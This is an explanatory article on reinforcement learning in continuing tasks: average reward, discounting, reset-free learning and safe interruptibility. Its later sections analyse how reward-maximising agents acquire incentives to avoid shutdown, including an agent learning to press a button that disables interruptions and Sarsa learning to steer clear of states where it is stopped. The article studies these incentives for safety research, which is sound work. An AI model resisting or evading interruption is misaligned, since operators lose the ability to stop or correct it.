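# Reinforcement learning without episodes: continuing tasks, average reward, reset-free learning and what interruption means in them

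## Episodes, resets and three ways to score behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can. Researchers usually arrange the learning in episodes, which are stretches of interaction that start from an initial state and end, with no reward carried over to the next episode. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a simulated robot's attempt to walk until it falls. Much of the work people want from agents consists of continuing tasks, in which the interaction never breaks into episodes and all later reward counts. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples, where nobody can put the world back to its starting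 point.

The difference affects how to score behaviour, how an agent can learn when nobody resets the world, and what it means to stop the agent partway. Ending an episode cuts off all later reward, but an interruption in a continuing task is just another transition between states, and the agent's score reflects whatever reward it earns or misses afterwards.

### A cleaning robot as a decision process

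At each time step, a robot vacuuming a flat is in some state, which covers its position, its battery charge and where the dust lies. It chooses an action, such as driving forward or heading for its charging dock. It then receives a reward, perhaps one point per gram of dust, and enters a new state.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as how full the dust bag is. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

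### Ending, resetting and cutting off value

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that lets users run such processes with two commands. Step carries out an action, and reset puts the world in an initial state and begins an episode. When a simulated walker falls over, three things usually happen together: the episode ends, the software stands the body up again at the start, and the learning algorithm counts everything after the fall as worth zero.

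*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) calls the end of an episode and the reset of the robot "independent events". A technician can return a robot arm to its rest position many times within one unbroken stream of experience. An episode can also end without a reset, in which case the next attempt starts in the state where the last one ended. Whether to cut off future value is a choice in the learning algorithm. In their continuing version of a walking task, Farrahi and Mahmood still stood the robot up after a fall, but the learner treated the fall as an ordinary transition to the state after the reset and kept counting later reward.

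Here, termination means only an end after which the agent's future value is zero by definition. Mathematically, this is the same as entering a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. A time limit is not a true termination, because the task could have continued if the experimenter had not stopped it. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car. If the race truly terminates after the last lap, the car can cross the line in a way that would wreck it a second later, but if the cut-off is arbitrary, it should drive as though the race continued.

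In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found both behaviours in the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent could observe the time remaining, and its task really ended at the time limit. It learned to fling itself forward in the last moments. Another agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps, but its algorithm kept counting value past the time limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

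### Three objectives

The usual score for an episodic task is the expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and the average runs over the possible starting states as well as over chance events along the way. In a continuing task there is no $T$, and the sum can grow without limit. A robot that cleans a little every day and one that cleans a lot would both score infinity.

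One remedy is to discount. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay:

$$v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right].$$

This sum is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it sets how far ahead rewards still matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

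The other remedy is to score the long-run rate of reward, which is known as the average reward or gain:

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t].$$

Under the average-reward criterion, a reward next year counts as much as a reward now, and no finite stretch of good or bad luck changes the score.

Discounting and averaging rewards can lead to different behaviour. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use a small test with two five-step loops that start from the same state. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the right loop gives a reward of 2 on its fifth. Going right averages 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2, so an agent that maximises average reward goes right. A discounting agent compares 1 with $2\gamma^4$ and goes left whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.84.

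The gap between episodic and continuing scores can be wider still. Pardo and colleagues give an example with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every step. If the episode ends at step $T$, the best plan is to wait in A until the last step and then jump, for a total reward of 1. If the task never ends, the agent should never jump, because jumping lowers its average reward from 0 to −1. A discounting agent should also stay in A for any $\gamma$ above one half, since the jump is worth $1 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is then negative. State B is a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and where it loses reward forever.

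### Differential value

Because average reward ignores any finite stretch, it cannot tell an agent which of two states is the better place to be right now. Differential value fills that gap. It measures how much more total reward a state yields than the average rate would, under a given policy. Wan, Naik and Sutton's definition starts from the agent's lead over the average after $k$ steps,

$$L_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + \dots + R_k \mid S_0 = s] - k\, r(\pi),$$

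and averages that lead over time:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{L_1(s) + \dots + L_n(s)}{n}.$$

The averaging is necessary when the lead never settles down.

Suppose the cleaning robot alternates between two states. In Cleaning it earns 2 and moves to Charging. In Charging it earns 0 and moves back. Its average reward is therefore 1 per step. After each step, we can subtract what the robot would have earned at that average rate from its total reward so far. If it starts in Cleaning, the difference is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which averages to 0.5. If it starts in Charging, the difference is −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, which averages to −0.5. These averages are the states' differential values, so starting in Cleaning is worth one point more in total than starting in Charging.

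A shorter way to get the same answer is to use the rule that a state's differential value equals the next reward, minus the average reward, plus the differential value of the next state. For Cleaning that gives $2 - 1 + (-0.5) = 0.5$. This rule alone determines only the difference between the two states' values. The actual numbers follow because differential values also average to zero over the states the policy visits.

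Discounted values contain the same information under a large constant, as the robot's figures show.

| | Cleaning | Charging |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 10.53 | 9.47 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 100.50 | 99.50 |
| Differential value | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split the discounted value of a state into three parts:

$$\text{discounted value} = \frac{\text{average reward}}{1-\gamma} + \text{differential value} + \text{error}.$$

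The error vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is 100 for both states, and the part that could guide a choice between them is about half a point either way. Noise in the value estimates can easily hide a difference this small, which is one reason some methods learn the average reward separately.

### Learning values from experience

The functions $v_\pi^\gamma$ and $\tilde v_\pi$ are value functions, which assign to each state the reward to expect from there on. A Q-function is more convenient for choosing actions. It gives the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate all these values.

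The direct way to estimate a state's value is to wait and see what rewards follow. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), one of the learners stored each whole episode and updated its estimates only once the episode had ended. In a continuing task, such a learner would never update. The alternative is bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate from a later estimate. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent shifts its estimate for $s$ towards $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$, where $\hat v(s')$ is its current estimate for the next state. At a true termination it shifts the estimate towards $r$ alone, because no rewards follow. Pardo and colleagues' correction for time limits keeps the second term when an episode ends only because time ran out.

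Q-learning and Sarsa are the two classic bootstrapping rules for Q-functions. Both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target $y$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

The step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The two rules differ only in the target:

$$y_{\text{Q-learning}} = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad y_{\text{Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

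In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses the maximum over all actions $b$, so its update is based on the action with the highest current value estimate, whether or not the agent takes that action.

Suppose the robot's estimate for its last move was 8 and the move earned 1. The robot is now in the hallway, where one action has an estimated value of 10 and another of 4, and it explores by taking the lower-valued one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the Q-learning target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, which raises the estimate for the last move to 8.2. The Sarsa target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, which lowers it to 7.66.

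Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its exploratory mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns the value of a different behaviour, one that always takes the action that looks best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the consequence with an agent that must walk beside a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off while it learns. Sarsa settles on a longer path further from the edge, because its value estimates account for the falls.

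Off-policy methods can learn from records of someone else's behaviour. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the maximum in the Q-learning rule tends to inflate the estimates, and that on-policy methods are usually more stable when a neural network replaces the table of values.

### Why a learner without resets needs a way back

With a table of values, Q-learning provably reaches the optimal Q-function if the step sizes shrink properly and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out this second condition. Resets help to meet it because they soon return the agent to the start, however badly an attempt goes. In a single stream of experience without resets, an agent that falls into a trap never again visits the states outside it, so the guarantee no longer holds.

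No algorithm can get round this. Suppose a robot faces two doors that lock behind it. It earns 1 point per step for ever behind one door, and nothing behind the other or while it stays outside. If it has no way to tell the doors apart, then for any strategy there is an arrangement of the doors in which it ends up with nothing at least half the time. Resets would let it try both doors and learn which is better, but without them a wrong choice is permanent. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) expresses this in terms of regret, the gap between the reward an optimal agent would have collected and what the learner collected. A useful guarantee has regret growing more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. No such guarantee is possible for decision processes in general, because the learner may enter a state from which it cannot reach the rewarding ones.

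Theorists therefore assume the agent has a way back. A decision process is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. It is weakly communicating if it consists of one such set of states, which the agent can never leave, plus some passing states that the agent eventually stops visiting whatever it does. For example, a robot that is unpacked and never returned to its box starts in a passing state. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (Wan and Sutton, 2022) describes this as the most general class in which a learner with a single stream of experience can be sure of finding a policy with the best possible average reward. The best achievable rate in a weakly communicating process is the same from every starting state, so an early mistake wastes time but does not lower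 the rate the agent can eventually reach.

The assumption concerns what the agent could do, so a particular policy may still visit only some of the states. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-state example in which staying put earns 1 and moving earns 0. An agent that never leaves its first state behaves optimally, but the process is still communicating because the agent could move to the other state.

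The assumption also doesn't guarantee that the way back is short. Bartlett and Tewari measure its length by the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes between the two states that are furthest apart. They cite an algorithm for communicating processes whose regret after $T$ steps grows roughly as $D S \sqrt{A T}$, for diameter $D$, $S$ states and $A$ actions. The average loss per step does shrink, but if recovering from the worst mistake takes ten thousand steps, the bound includes a factor of ten thousand.

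Whether a real or simulated task meets the condition often depends on how someone built it. A cleaning robot tangled in cables is in a trap, unless one of its actions is to ask a person to put it back on its dock. For their experiments without resets, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu widened the range of the leg joints on a simulated four-legged robot so that it could recover after flipping over. They cite the Hopper as a task that fails the condition, because it cannot stand up again after falling.

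## A warehouse robot switched off in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so its reward is 1 per step, compared with 0.6 for sorting. The step of going outside earns no reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it indoors, which also earns the robot no reward. This gives the robot "more incentive to stay inside", because the interruptions are part of the task as the robot experiences it.

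Orseau and Armstrong make this point in words and a small diagram, without scoring the robot's options. The scores and thresholds below are new calculations from their numbers. They assume that the robot is still outside after carrying each box, so carrying leads from the outside state back to itself. Without this assumption, going out would not be the best plan even if there were no interruptions. The phrase "carry boxes inside" could also mean that every carry ends indoors, but the robot would then alternate between a step worth 0 and a step worth 1, for an average of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it gets from sorting. Under the assumed reading, each step outside brings a box with probability one half and a shutdown with probability one half.

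### The same robot under three objectives

If nobody interrupts it, the robot that goes out earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, so its average reward is 1. Sorting averages 0.6. With rain, a trip takes one step to walk out, an average of one step that earns a box (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), and one step of shutdown. The robot therefore averages one box every three steps, for an average reward of 1/3.

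For the discounted score, take γ = 0.9 and start the robot inside. Sorting is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Going out without interruptions is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the stream of ones starts a step late. With rain, the values of the two states depend on each other:

$$v(\text{out}) = \tfrac12\,[1 + 0.9\,v(\text{out})] + \tfrac12\,[0 + 0.9\,v(\text{in})], \qquad v(\text{in}) = 0.9\,v(\text{out}).$$

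Substituting the second equation into the first gives $v(\text{out}) = 0.5/0.145 \approx 3.45$, and so $v(\text{in}) \approx 3.10$.

The episodic version lasts ten steps unless a shutdown ends it sooner. Sorting earns 6 in total, and going out earns 9 if it never rains. With rain, the robot spends the first step walking and then collects ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512, which is just under 1.

| | Sort inside | Go out, no rain | Go out, rain half the time |
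|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Ten steps, shutdown ends the episode | 6 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Ten steps, robot resumes after shutdown | 6 | 9 | 3.1 |

All the objectives favour going out in dry weather and staying in when it rains, so the bias that worried Orseau and Armstrong exists however one scores the robot, but its size depends on the scoring. The last two rows describe the same ten steps of weather, and the gap of about 2.1 between them is the reward the robot would have earned after going back to work if the episode had not ended.

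### Longer shutdowns, rarer rain

Suppose each shutdown takes $d$ steps. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks whose steps have different durations and defines the score as total reward divided by total time. For the robot, that is one box per trip of $2 + d$ steps, or an average of $1/(2+d)$. A ten-step shutdown lowers the average to 1/12. Even with an instantaneous shutdown ($d = 0$), the average is 1/2, below the 0.6 for sorting, because the robot has to walk out again each time.

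The frequency matters as well. If the chance of a shutdown at each step outside is $p$ instead of one half, the robot carries $(1-p)/p$ boxes per trip on average, and the average reward becomes

$$\frac{1-p}{1+pd}.$$

With one-step shutdowns, going out is better than sorting when $p$ is below 25%. With ten-step shutdowns, the limit drops to about 6%. Discounting at γ = 0.9 lowers the one-step limit from 25% to about 21%, because the robot has to walk without reward before it gets to the boxes.

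Orseau and Armstrong's robot can avoid the rain only by staying in. We can measure how strong its incentive to avoid interruptions is by giving it another option: $n$ steps of unrewarded work inside, after which nobody can interrupt it again. Under average reward, the work is worth doing for any finite $n$, because it raises the long-run reward rate from 0.6 to 1. At γ = 0.9, the robot compares $0.9^n \times 9$ with 6 and works for at most three steps. In the ten-step episode, it compares $9 - n$ with 6 and gains only if the work takes one or two steps. It must also repeat the work whenever a reset restores the interruptions.

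*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an episodic test with an option of this kind. An agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A cell in the corridor stops it with probability one half and holds it there, still losing points, until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can first step on a button that disables the interruption, but this lengthens its route. If the direct route took ten steps, taking it would score 40 or −100 with equal probability, an average of −30. Pressing the button would then give a higher average score if the detour added fewer than 70 steps. Leike and colleagues want an agent that leaves the button alone, so they grade it with a hidden performance score that equals the reward only in episodes without an interruption.

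They also point out that if a shutdown means a return of 0, an agent has a reason to prevent it when it expects positive reward and to cause it when it expects negative reward. The same holds in the continuing warehouse task. Suppose we subtract 2 points for running costs on every step the robot is switched on, so that carrying gives −1, sorting −1.4 and walking out −2, while a shutdown still gives 0. With ten-step shutdowns, going out in the rain now averages −3/12 = −0.25 per step, which is better than the −1 the robot would average outside without interruptions. If the running costs also applied during shutdowns, every average would be 2 lower than it was without them, and the ranking would not change.

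### A single interruption

Now suppose that it never rains, the robot is outside carrying boxes, and somebody shuts it down once, for $d$ steps. Its average reward is still 1, as it would be after any finite loss. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call average reward "often too asymptotic", and this is an example. An agent that maximizes only average reward has no reason to avoid or accept a single interruption of any finite length.

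Differential value shows the loss. If the shutdown itself pays nothing, it costs

$$d \times r(\pi) + \tilde v_\pi(\text{state where the robot stopped}) - \tilde v_\pi(\text{state where it resumes}).$$

The first term is the reward the robot would normally have collected in that time. The other two account for the robot ending up in a worse place. The carrying robot's average reward is 1, and its differential values are 0 outside and −1 inside, because from inside it has to spend a step walking out. It therefore loses $d + 1$ in total. A sorting robot loses only $0.6d$, because it resumes where it left off.

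An agent that ranks policies by average reward and breaks ties by differential value would therefore give up almost $d + 1$ points to prevent the shutdown, whether it is due tomorrow or in ten years. A discounting agent's loss depends on how far away the shutdown is. When the shutdown begins, the loss is $10 - 9 \times 0.9^d$, which is 1.9 for a one-step shutdown. Fifty steps earlier, the loss from the same shutdown is only 0.01. The loss never exceeds 10, even if the shutdown lasts forever, whereas $d + 1$ has no upper limit.

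Orseau and Armstrong mention an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give an agent "compensatory rewards" that cancel the bias from a single interruption. On these figures, a reward of 2 would make the robot indifferent to a one-step shutdown under average reward. The same reward works when the interruptions recur. With rain half the time, each three-step trip then earns 1 for the box and 2 for the shutdown, which brings the average back to 1. But the compensation has to be exact. At 3 points per shutdown, the robot averages 4/3 in the rain, more than it could earn in dry weather. Orseau and Armstrong's own remedy changes which behaviour the agent learns from, and they prove theorems about it for particular learning algorithms.

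They leave open what to do about scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. In these cases they want an agent that prepares for the interruption without resisting it. Preparation cannot reduce the first term of the formula, but an agent with advance notice could reduce the rest by stopping where it is easy to resume.

### Switched off for good

Permanent shutdown is a state that pays nothing and that the robot never leaves. Suppose that after every step, wherever the robot is and whatever it has done, there is a chance $q$ that someone switches it off for good. A reward that lies $k$ steps further on arrives only if the robot gets through $k$ of these draws, which has probability $(1-q)^k$. Its expected discounted reward is then

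$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (1-q)^k\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+k+1}] = v_\pi^{\gamma(1-q)}(s),$$

where the expectation on the left is for a robot that nobody switches off. The chance of shutdown does exactly what a smaller discount factor would do. With no other discounting, a 10% chance per step is the same as γ = 0.9, so the 6 and 9 in the discounted row of the table are also the total rewards that an undiscounted robot could expect over a working life of ten steps on average.

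In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) state this identity and give "someone shutting down a robot" as one example. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies it to choosing sensible discount factors for industrial plants. A process that runs in hourly steps and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years would need a γ of about 0.999998.

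The match with ordinary discounting depends on knowing the rate of shutdown. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats the rate as uncertain, so each step the robot survives is evidence that the rate is low. With one natural spread of beliefs around an average rate of 0.1 per step, the chance of still running after 50 steps is 1/6, compared with less than 1% if the rate is known to be 0.1. Distant rewards then count for much more than they would under a fixed discount factor.

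It also matters that the robot cannot influence the chance of shutdown. A uniform risk $q$ makes it more short-sighted. Going out beats sorting only if the combined factor $\gamma(1-q)$ exceeds 0.6, so at γ = 0.9 a risk above one third per step would keep it indoors. But because the risk is the same everywhere, the robot has no reason to prefer one place as safer than another. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. If the rain shutdown were permanent, for example, the risk would exist only outside. At γ = 0.9, going out would then be worth 0.82 against 6 for sorting, and the average reward for going out would be 0.

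That zero does not depend on how likely the shutdown is. Suppose the chance of a permanent shutdown is one in a million per step outside and zero inside. The robot could expect to carry about a million boxes, but someone would eventually switch it off, so its average reward is 0 instead of the 1 it would get without the risk. Sorting inside has a higher average, 0.6. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that average reward is in general not a continuous function of the policy, and a policy that takes a fatal action with a tiny probability shows why. At γ = 0.9, the one-in-a-million risk reduces the value of working outside by only about 0.0001 from 10, so the robot chooses to go outside.

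So the average-reward agent would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid a small risk of permanent shutdown, if some policy avoids it altogether, while the discounting agent would give up almost none. Neither seems right for a real warehouse. Adding a safety limit to a discounted objective does not necessarily help. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces separate survival requirements for every future step with a single discounted one, a weighted average in which early steps count most. That makes the problem much simpler, but at γ = 0.9 a robot that is certain to run for 44 steps and then stop for good still has a discounted survival probability of 99%.

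### When every policy ends in shutdown

If the robot risks permanent shutdown at every step, whatever it does, then every policy has an average reward of 0, including sorting, carrying and standing still. A robot with a 10% risk per step would earn 9 by going out and 6 by sorting, but its average reward would be the same for both.

Differential value, usually called the bias in the technical literature, can distinguish between policies with the same average reward. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the best average reward. When the average is 0, there is nothing to subtract, so the bias is the expected total reward before the shutdown, 9 or 6. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or move to a place that also gives no reward,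 collecting +1 or −1 on the way. Both choices average 0 whichever sign the reward has. The bias-optimal choice is to leave if the reward is +1 and stay if it is −1.

Sometimes the totals tie as well. Suppose the robot can earn 2 points immediately and then shut down for good, or earn 1 point now and 1 on the next step before shutting down. Both plans total 2. Boone and Tuynman define a sequence of further criteria to break such ties. Each level repeats the bias calculation, using the negative of the previous level's bias as the reward. The first plan passes through states with biases 2 and 0, which gives −2 at the next level. The second passes through states with biases 2, 1 and 0, which gives −3, so the first plan ranks higher.

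A policy that is optimal at every level is Blackwell optimal. Equivalently, it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. In the example the discounted scores are 2 and 1 + γ, so the quick plan is better for any γ below 1. For the original robot in dry weather the threshold is 0.6, and going out beats sorting for any discount factor above it. Every finite decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy, though Dewanto and Gallagher stress that the threshold differs from task to task and is hard to determine even when all the probabilities are known. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to step-by-step reasoning, where Blackwell optimality selects the policy with the shortest responses among the policies that succeed most often.

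Learning such policies from experience is harder than defining them. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm recommends the right policy for any level of the ladder with a probability that approaches 1. But it can confirm its answer in finite time only if a single policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for average reward and bias, because noisy data can't prove that two averages are exactly equal. Their results also assume a communicating process, which permanent shutdown rules out. In 1996 the review *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* found that none of the algorithms it covered could reliably pick out bias-optimal policies. Yu and Heidt now have an algorithm that aims at near-bias-optimal policies and allows for irreversible moves. It requires advance knowledge of which states can lead to which, and it may need data from several runs, since a run yields no new data once the robot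 has shut down.

The alternative is to change the model so that the shutdown is no longer the end. Dewanto and Gallagher replace the final state with one that leads back to a starting state, as if a new robot took over, so average reward can rank the policies again. With a 10% risk per step and one step without reward for the replacement, going out averages 9/11 and sorting 6/11. But this measures the rate of reward across many robots instead of one robot's total, and the two measures can rank policies differently. A job that earned 2 points and wrecked the robot at once would have the lowest total of the three but the highest average, at 2 points every two steps.

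## Interrupting Q-learning and Sarsa when there are no episodes

In the warehouse, each shutdown was part of the robot's environment, like the rain, so a robot that maximised reward had a reason to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour that leaves the rules of the environment unchanged. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a different policy for a while, and its record shows the forced actions as though it had chosen them.

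Their interruption scheme is a triple $\langle I, \theta, \pi^{\text{INT}} \rangle$. The initiation function $I$ gives the probability that the history so far calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a stop signal. The bound $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys such a call at step $t$. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ chooses the actions in the meantime, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. If the agent's own policy, the base policy, is $\pi$, then after a history $h$ it behaves according to

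$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The agent lives through one unending stream of experience, which Orseau and Armstrong score by discounted reward, so an interruption cuts off no value.

To judge whether the interruptions have distorted its learning, take the history $h_t$ that the interrupted agent has produced by step $t$ and suppose that nobody ever interrupts it again. Compare the value of the best possible policy from that point, $V^*(h_t)$, with the value of the base policy, $V^{\pi}(h_t)$. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

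$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \bigl[V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr] = 0$$

with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. Both policies start from the agent's own history because, in a world with traps, it may already have made a mistake that no policy can repair. The definition therefore ignores any reward the agent lost on the way.

### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

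Suppose an operator wants to interrupt the robot every time it reaches a certain doorway. If $\theta$ were 1, the robot would never try its own actions there and could not learn what they lead to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$ approach 1 slowly. In one of their schedules, on the $n$-th visit to a state, the robot explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and ignores a call to stop with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions available, the chance of trying any particular one is at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound, so the robot tries every action infinitely often. If the chance of ignoring a call shrank like $1/n$ instead, the corresponding sum would be finite, and the robot might try some actions only finitely many times.

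Their other schedule depends on time, with $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$. If $c' = 1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of calls after a million steps. If it were told to stand still for the next million steps, it would choose its own action on about 70,000 of them. A smaller $c'$ reduces this number but slows exploration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. An agent that ignores some calls by design would not meet that standard.

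### A policy that learns to dodge interruptions

An agent can do as well as possible under interruptions and still fail the test. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* gives 0.9 and leads back to state 1. In state 2, action *a* also gives 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take *b*, which gives 0.

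Without interruptions, the agent should always take *a*, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose $\theta$ is at least 0.5. An agent that takes *a* in state 1 earns 1 immediately, an average of at most 0.5 on the next step, and at most 1 on each step after that. Its value is at most

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75.$$

If it always takes *b* in state 1, its value is 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, because it never enters state 2 and so nobody interrupts it. Staying in state 1 is therefore the policy that earns the most under interruptions. If the interruptions stopped, that policy would still be worth 0.2 less than the best one at every step, so it fails even the weaker version of the definition.

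### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Suppose the agent has just taken *a* in state 1 and arrived in state 2. Without interruptions, the true values of *a* and *b* in state 2 are 2 and 1. Q-learning's target for *a* in state 1 is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whatever the agent does next. If an interruption then forces *b*, the agent gains another accurate sample of what *b* does in state 2. Interruptions change how often the agent tries each action but not what it learns from each try. If it tries every action in every state infinitely often and explores less and less, its base policy becomes optimal. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

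Sarsa's target depends on the agent's next action, so when an interruption forces *b*, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. When $\theta$ is at least 0.5, the targets for *a* average at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 the agent can get by repeating *b*. So Sarsa learns to stay in state 1.

The repair changes one term. In Safe Sarsa, the agent still carries out the forced action, but for the update it draws a separate action from its base policy:

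$$y_{\text{Safe Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

If the base policy would take *a* in state 2, the target is 2 even when an interruption forces *b*. Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Sarsa without interruptions.

Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network learners in their corridor with the off switch. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button that disables interruptions, while Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. But they first had to change Rainbow's code to record the action the agent carried out ("up") instead of the one it had proposed ("left"). Otherwise Rainbow would have found that "left" often failed in that cell, and would again have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

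Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. Recording forced stops this way would keep the warehouse robot going out in the rain, even though it would get nearly twice as much discounted reward from sorting.

### What the theorems leave out

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite, communicating process and endless exploration, so they do not cover permanent shutdown. For less restricted worlds, Orseau and Armstrong prove only the weaker property, for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down, but it is uncomputable, so nobody could build it.

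Safe interruptibility also does not solve the problem of scheduled interruptions, because an agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come has no reason to prepare for one.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has already written the correct reward function, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do from interruptions. Robot learning often assumes that no such function is available. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots with no known reward function, where a learner treats each emergency stop as a reward of −1 and everything else as 0. They found that avoiding stops is often too weak a goal. When a supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander only for descending too fast near the ground, one method learned to stay away from the ground. Their method, which keeps the policy close to an earlier,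 partly competent one, learned to land. Ignoring interruptions makes sense if the reward function is correct, but if it is missing or wrong, they may be the best evidence of what the operator wants.

### On-policy and off-policy are the wrong categories

Leike and colleagues related the difference between A2C and Rainbow to on-policy and off-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not predict how a learner responds to having its actions modified. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual model. This function gives the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ carries out action $a$ in state $s$. The model covers interruptions, damaged motors, safety filters and supervisors who inspect the whole policy before letting the agent act.

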